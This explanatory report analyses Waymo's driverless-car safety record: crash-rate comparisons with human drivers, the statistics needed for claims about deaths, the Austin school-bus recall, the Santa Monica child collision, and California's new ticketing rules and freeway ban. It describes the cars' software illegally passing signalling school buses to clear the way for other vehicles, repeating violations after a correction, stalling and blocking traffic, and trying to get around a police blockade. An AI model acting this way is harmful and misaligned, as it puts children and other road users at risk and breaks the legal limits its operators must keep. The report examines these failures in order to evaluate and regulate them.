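The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers did.

The company has since applied the same method to all 271.3 million miles. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals come from a simple Poisson calculation on these counts and treat the human figure as exact.

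| Crashes | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

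Rear-end collisions account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so the 88 crashes include any in which a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo. A defensive driver lowers the risk of being hit from behind by braking early and gently. A regulator would want to know how many of the 88 crashes followed sudden braking by the Waymo.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, which requires no mileage figures. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's, but a mix of crash types can't show whether the total number of crashes fell.

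### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It compares crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure would make the company look worse than it is.

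Waymo employees did the analysis, so their choices need checking. The company publishes its counts and mileage so that others can repeat the work. One choice was to raise the crash figure for human drivers because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

Another objection is that a driverless taxi often carries nobody who could be hurt. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car. It also reports an 82% fall in crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened, and a Waymo's airbags open even when the car is empty.

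The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, some of them in old cars. Newer cars explain little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo, of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Nobody has made the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers because, as Waymo points out, no one knows how many miles they drive.

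The size of the reduction also depends on the city. Human drivers are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets Waymo uses, but only 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.86, so its reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. If a regulator set the pass mark as a percentage below the local human crash rate, cars would pass most easily in cities where that rate is highest.

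An accident count without mileage misleads in the other direction. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although its crash rate per mile was falling.

The evidence supports a large reduction in injury crashes, but only on the kind of road where Waymo collected it. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo uses a safety case to claim that its cars are safe enough before it releases new software, and doesn't offer the comparison as proof of that claim.

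### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Suppose deaths occur independently at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, an analyst can therefore be 95% confident that

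r < 3/n

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate since 2014 at around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. To show that a fleet's rate is below 1.09 per 100 million, the fleet must drive

n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. The International Transport Forum's figure of one death per 74 million miles is a higher rate, so it led to a lower requirement of 222 million.

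Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, but the calculation requires that distance without any deaths, including in crashes that someone else caused. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles and two raise it to about 578 million. A safer fleet can also fail the test through bad luck. With half the human death rate, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

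Driving 275 million miles would also take Waymo more than two and a half years at the rate NHTSA gave in October 2025, about two million miles a week. Waymo replaces its software many times in such a period, and it pools crash data across versions because a single version has too few crashes to analyse. A dangerous change in one version could therefore go unnoticed in the pooled data. Waymo released software with such a change in August 2025.

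### Why the cars drove past school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals, including flashing red lights and a sign that swings out from its side. Children may be crossing in front of the bus, where an approaching driver can't see them, so the law requires the caution that a defensive driver would show beside the parked van.

| Date | Event |
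|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do |
| 22 September | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on too early |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a correction across the fleet |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall report covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 11 December – 14 January 2026 | Waymo's cars illegally pass Austin school buses at least five more times |
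| November 2026 | NHTSA begins examining whether the correction worked |

In the incidents that led to the recall, the cars slowed or stopped for the school bus and then moved off while it was still signalling. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains why. The software already had features to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. With the new prediction method, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove past the school bus to clear the way, when it should have kept waiting.

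Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for a signalling school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. The kind of rulebook described earlier would have stated that priority explicitly, and an inspector could have checked it before release.

The company linked 12 citations to this fault. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations by late November, so some may have had another cause. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district's lawyers complained that Waymo's cars had averaged 1.5 violations a week and had committed five since the company wrote on 5 November to reassure the district. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the correction. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, too late to have involved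 uncorrected cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 by mid-January.

The violation on 12 January had a different cause, at least in part. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the federal accident investigators at the NTSB, gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then queried a remote assistant, a Waymo worker who can give the car information, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

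The software had stopped the car correctly and sent a sensible query to a human assistant, who gave the wrong answer. A regulator would still count the result as an illegal pass. A safety filter that made the car wait whenever it detected an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant replied, could have prevented it. But a false detection might then have left the car stuck in the road. Investigators have not yet determined a probable cause.

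NHTSA's later inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The company says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

### A low crash rate with a repeated failure

None of the illegal passes that Waymo attributed to the software fault caused a collision, so they added nothing to the crash comparison. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injured a child (an assumed figure), 24 passes would add an average of 0.0024 injury crashes to Waymo's total of about 180, and even a much longer series would barely change the comparison. A fleet can therefore do well overall while its failures concentrate in one kind of situation, as can a system trained under an average limit.

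Crash data could not have exposed the faulty software in time either. The cars used it for about nine weeks and drove about 18 million miles. At Waymo's usual rate, the expected number of serious-injury crashes over that distance is 0.2. Even at five times that rate, it would be only one.

Assistant Chief Pickford of the district's police said about 98% of people who received a school-bus citation in the autumn term did not get a second. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune (2026). The comparison isn't quite fair, because one person meets few school buses, while Waymo's cars all share the same software and together meet thousands a week nationwide, according to the company's chief safety officer (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Humans also broke this law often. The district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations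 since August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

But Pickford is right that a driver who gets a ticket can change by the next morning, while a car will repeat its mistake until its software is updated, and so will every other car in the fleet. The advantage of a fleet is that one good correction should fix every car, although in Austin it took more than one.

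### Near misses, hard braking and what they leave out

Waymo found the fault by counting events less harmful than a crash. Its monitoring detected the incident on 22 September, and its engineers traced the cause in October while investigating a rise in how often cars passed school buses. Safety engineers call such measures leading indicators because they can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt.

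Events such as hard braking are useful mainly because they are common. If a fleet brakes hard once every 1,000 miles (an assumed figure), it will record 2,000 events in a week of two million miles. An update that raised the rate by 10% would bring the next week's total to about 2,200, a bigger difference than chance would normally produce. At the same mileage, Waymo would have only about one serious-injury crash a year, so a 10% rise in those would take more than two centuries to detect. California now requires companies to report hard braking and stuck vehicles as well as collisions, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026).

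Hard braking is still a poor measure of defensive driving on its own. A car that passes the parked van at 30 mph doesn't brake unless a child appears. A car that pulls away gently past a school bus doesn't brake hard either, so counting hard braking would not have detected any of the series in Austin. An authority that rewarded low hard-braking counts would also discourage developers from making cars brake hard for a child.

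Near misses are a more direct measure of the danger, but like the indicators that the European Commission tested, they don't show how fast a car passes a van when nobody steps out.

Using a separate indicator for each kind of hazard avoids this problem. For school buses, it would be the share of signalling buses that the cars pass illegally. As with Tesla's stop signs, Waymo would need 30,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its cars fail at fewer than about one in 10,000. At 3,000 encounters a week, a rate consistent with its safety chief's "thousands", that would take ten school weeks. The company's record since March could therefore be strong evidence, provided somebody checked video of the encounters. An absence of citations is weaker evidence, because a violation may go unrecorded if the bus has no camera.

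### The attentive driver and a child in Santa Monica

Waymo compares its cars with average drivers and, for collision avoidance, also with a reference model called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), which simulates a sober person already looking at the danger. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who may be looking at a phone, and it serves much the same purpose as the model drivers in UN Regulation No. 157.

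An engineer places the reference driver in a conflict and calculates whether that driver would avoid the collision and, if not, how fast the impact would be. The engineer then compares the result with what Waymo's software does in the same conflict. In related work, the company's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond.

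On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near her primary school in Santa Monica after she ran into the road from behind a vehicle that hid her, the hazard this reference has used throughout. She reported minor injuries. Federal regulators first described the vehicle hiding her as a double-parked SUV. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives the investigators' later account that she got out of the last car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it.

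Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The difference is plausible because, at a braking rate of 7 m/s², a driver who started braking 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo would hit her at 14 mph instead of 6. It also matters a great deal to the child, since a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph.

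Yet the comparison covers only what happened after she appeared, and apparently gives the human the same initial speed of 17 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that slows from 17 mph to 6 mph therefore covers enough road to stop completely from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

If the car had slowed by 2 mph, to 15 mph, before she appeared, it would have stopped before reaching her, assuming the same distance, response time and braking. The software's fast reaction only made the collision less severe.

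The presence of other children and a crossing guard suggests that a careful driver would have been going more slowly. In the earlier calculation for a child who runs out beside a van, the safe speed was only about 8 mph. Blad reports that NHTSA's investigation will examine how the car is meant to behave near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, including whether it keeps to the speed limit. The investigation therefore covers how the car approached the scene, which the comparison with the reference driver does not.

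Good driving involves more than avoiding crashes, and Waymo says it also evaluates driving behaviour, the vehicle's design and the company's operations before each software release. A reference driver for approaching hazards would give the behaviour evaluations a benchmark. It would need to choose its speed from what it can see, such as a school, a queue of cars and a crossing guard, before any conflict arises.

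### When caution gets in the way

In 2025, Waymo made its cars drive more assertively. It reasoned that a car that waits too long obstructs traffic, and that other drivers can't tell what it will do next.

When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco that December, Waymo's cars stalled at junctions while they waited for confirmation from remote workers, and blocked traffic across the city. Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, also mentions a Waymo in Austin that officials said had blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting. Cars can cause harm this way without hitting anyone, and a crash table would not include either incident.

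Waymo has also drawn complaints about the opposite fault. In September 2025, a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers in San Bruno, California. In November 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a Waymo had tried to get around highway patrol cars on a San Francisco freeway. These are single incidents, and neither shows that the more assertive style was the cause. The school-bus fault isn't evidence that this style causes faults either, because the features for keeping out of the way were older than the August release. But it does show how a system can go wrong when it ranks avoiding obstruction above staying put.

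Some assertive driving does not reduce safety. A car can edge forward at a junction to show that it intends to go, or move promptly into a gap that is long enough. It becomes dangerous when the car accepts a shorter gap or passes the van faster because somebody is waiting behind. A regulator could address both safety and obstruction by requiring a minimum safety margin and separately measuring obstruction, for instance by how many minutes a stationary car blocks a lane. Slowing from 30 to 8 mph over the 20 metres beside a van adds about four seconds, which is trivial compared with the delay caused by a car stuck in a junction.

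### Tickets, permits and the freeway ban

After the U-turn in San Bruno, the officers could not write a ticket, because California allowed them to issue one only to a human driver. That changed on 1 July 2026. Under rules that carry out a 2024 state law, police can issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the company, as Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) explains. The process runs as follows:

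1. An officer sees a driverless car commit a moving violation and issues the notice.
2. The company reports the details to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in serious cases.
3. The DMV reviews the incident and investigates if necessary.
4. If the company can't correct the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. It can also limit where, how fast and in what conditions the cars drive.

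Emergency officials can now also order driverless cars to leave an area within two minutes, and companies must answer the officials' calls within 30 seconds.

Phil Koopman, a researcher on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that a fine of several hundred dollars means much to a large technology company. He thinks the record of violations matters more, because it lets the DMV act on patterns. A regulator needs a pattern to prove a tendency. But police can record only violations of traffic law, and passing the parked van at 30 mph may not be illegal.

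The DMV used its power over permits on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo from all California freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department cited repeated entries into active construction zones, including a closure near Burlingame that three Waymos entered. No one was hurt there. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June because the software could enter closed construction zones, and the latest incidents happened after the company had taken corrective action. It has since suspended freeway service in other states too.

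The ban covers only freeways, where the failure occurred, so Waymo may continue on ordinary streets, where its crash record is strong. To return to freeways, it must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and a low average crash rate won't be enough. Austin's school district had asked for a similarly narrow restriction, that Waymo pause while children were travelling to and from school. The company refused, and the district had no power over its permit.
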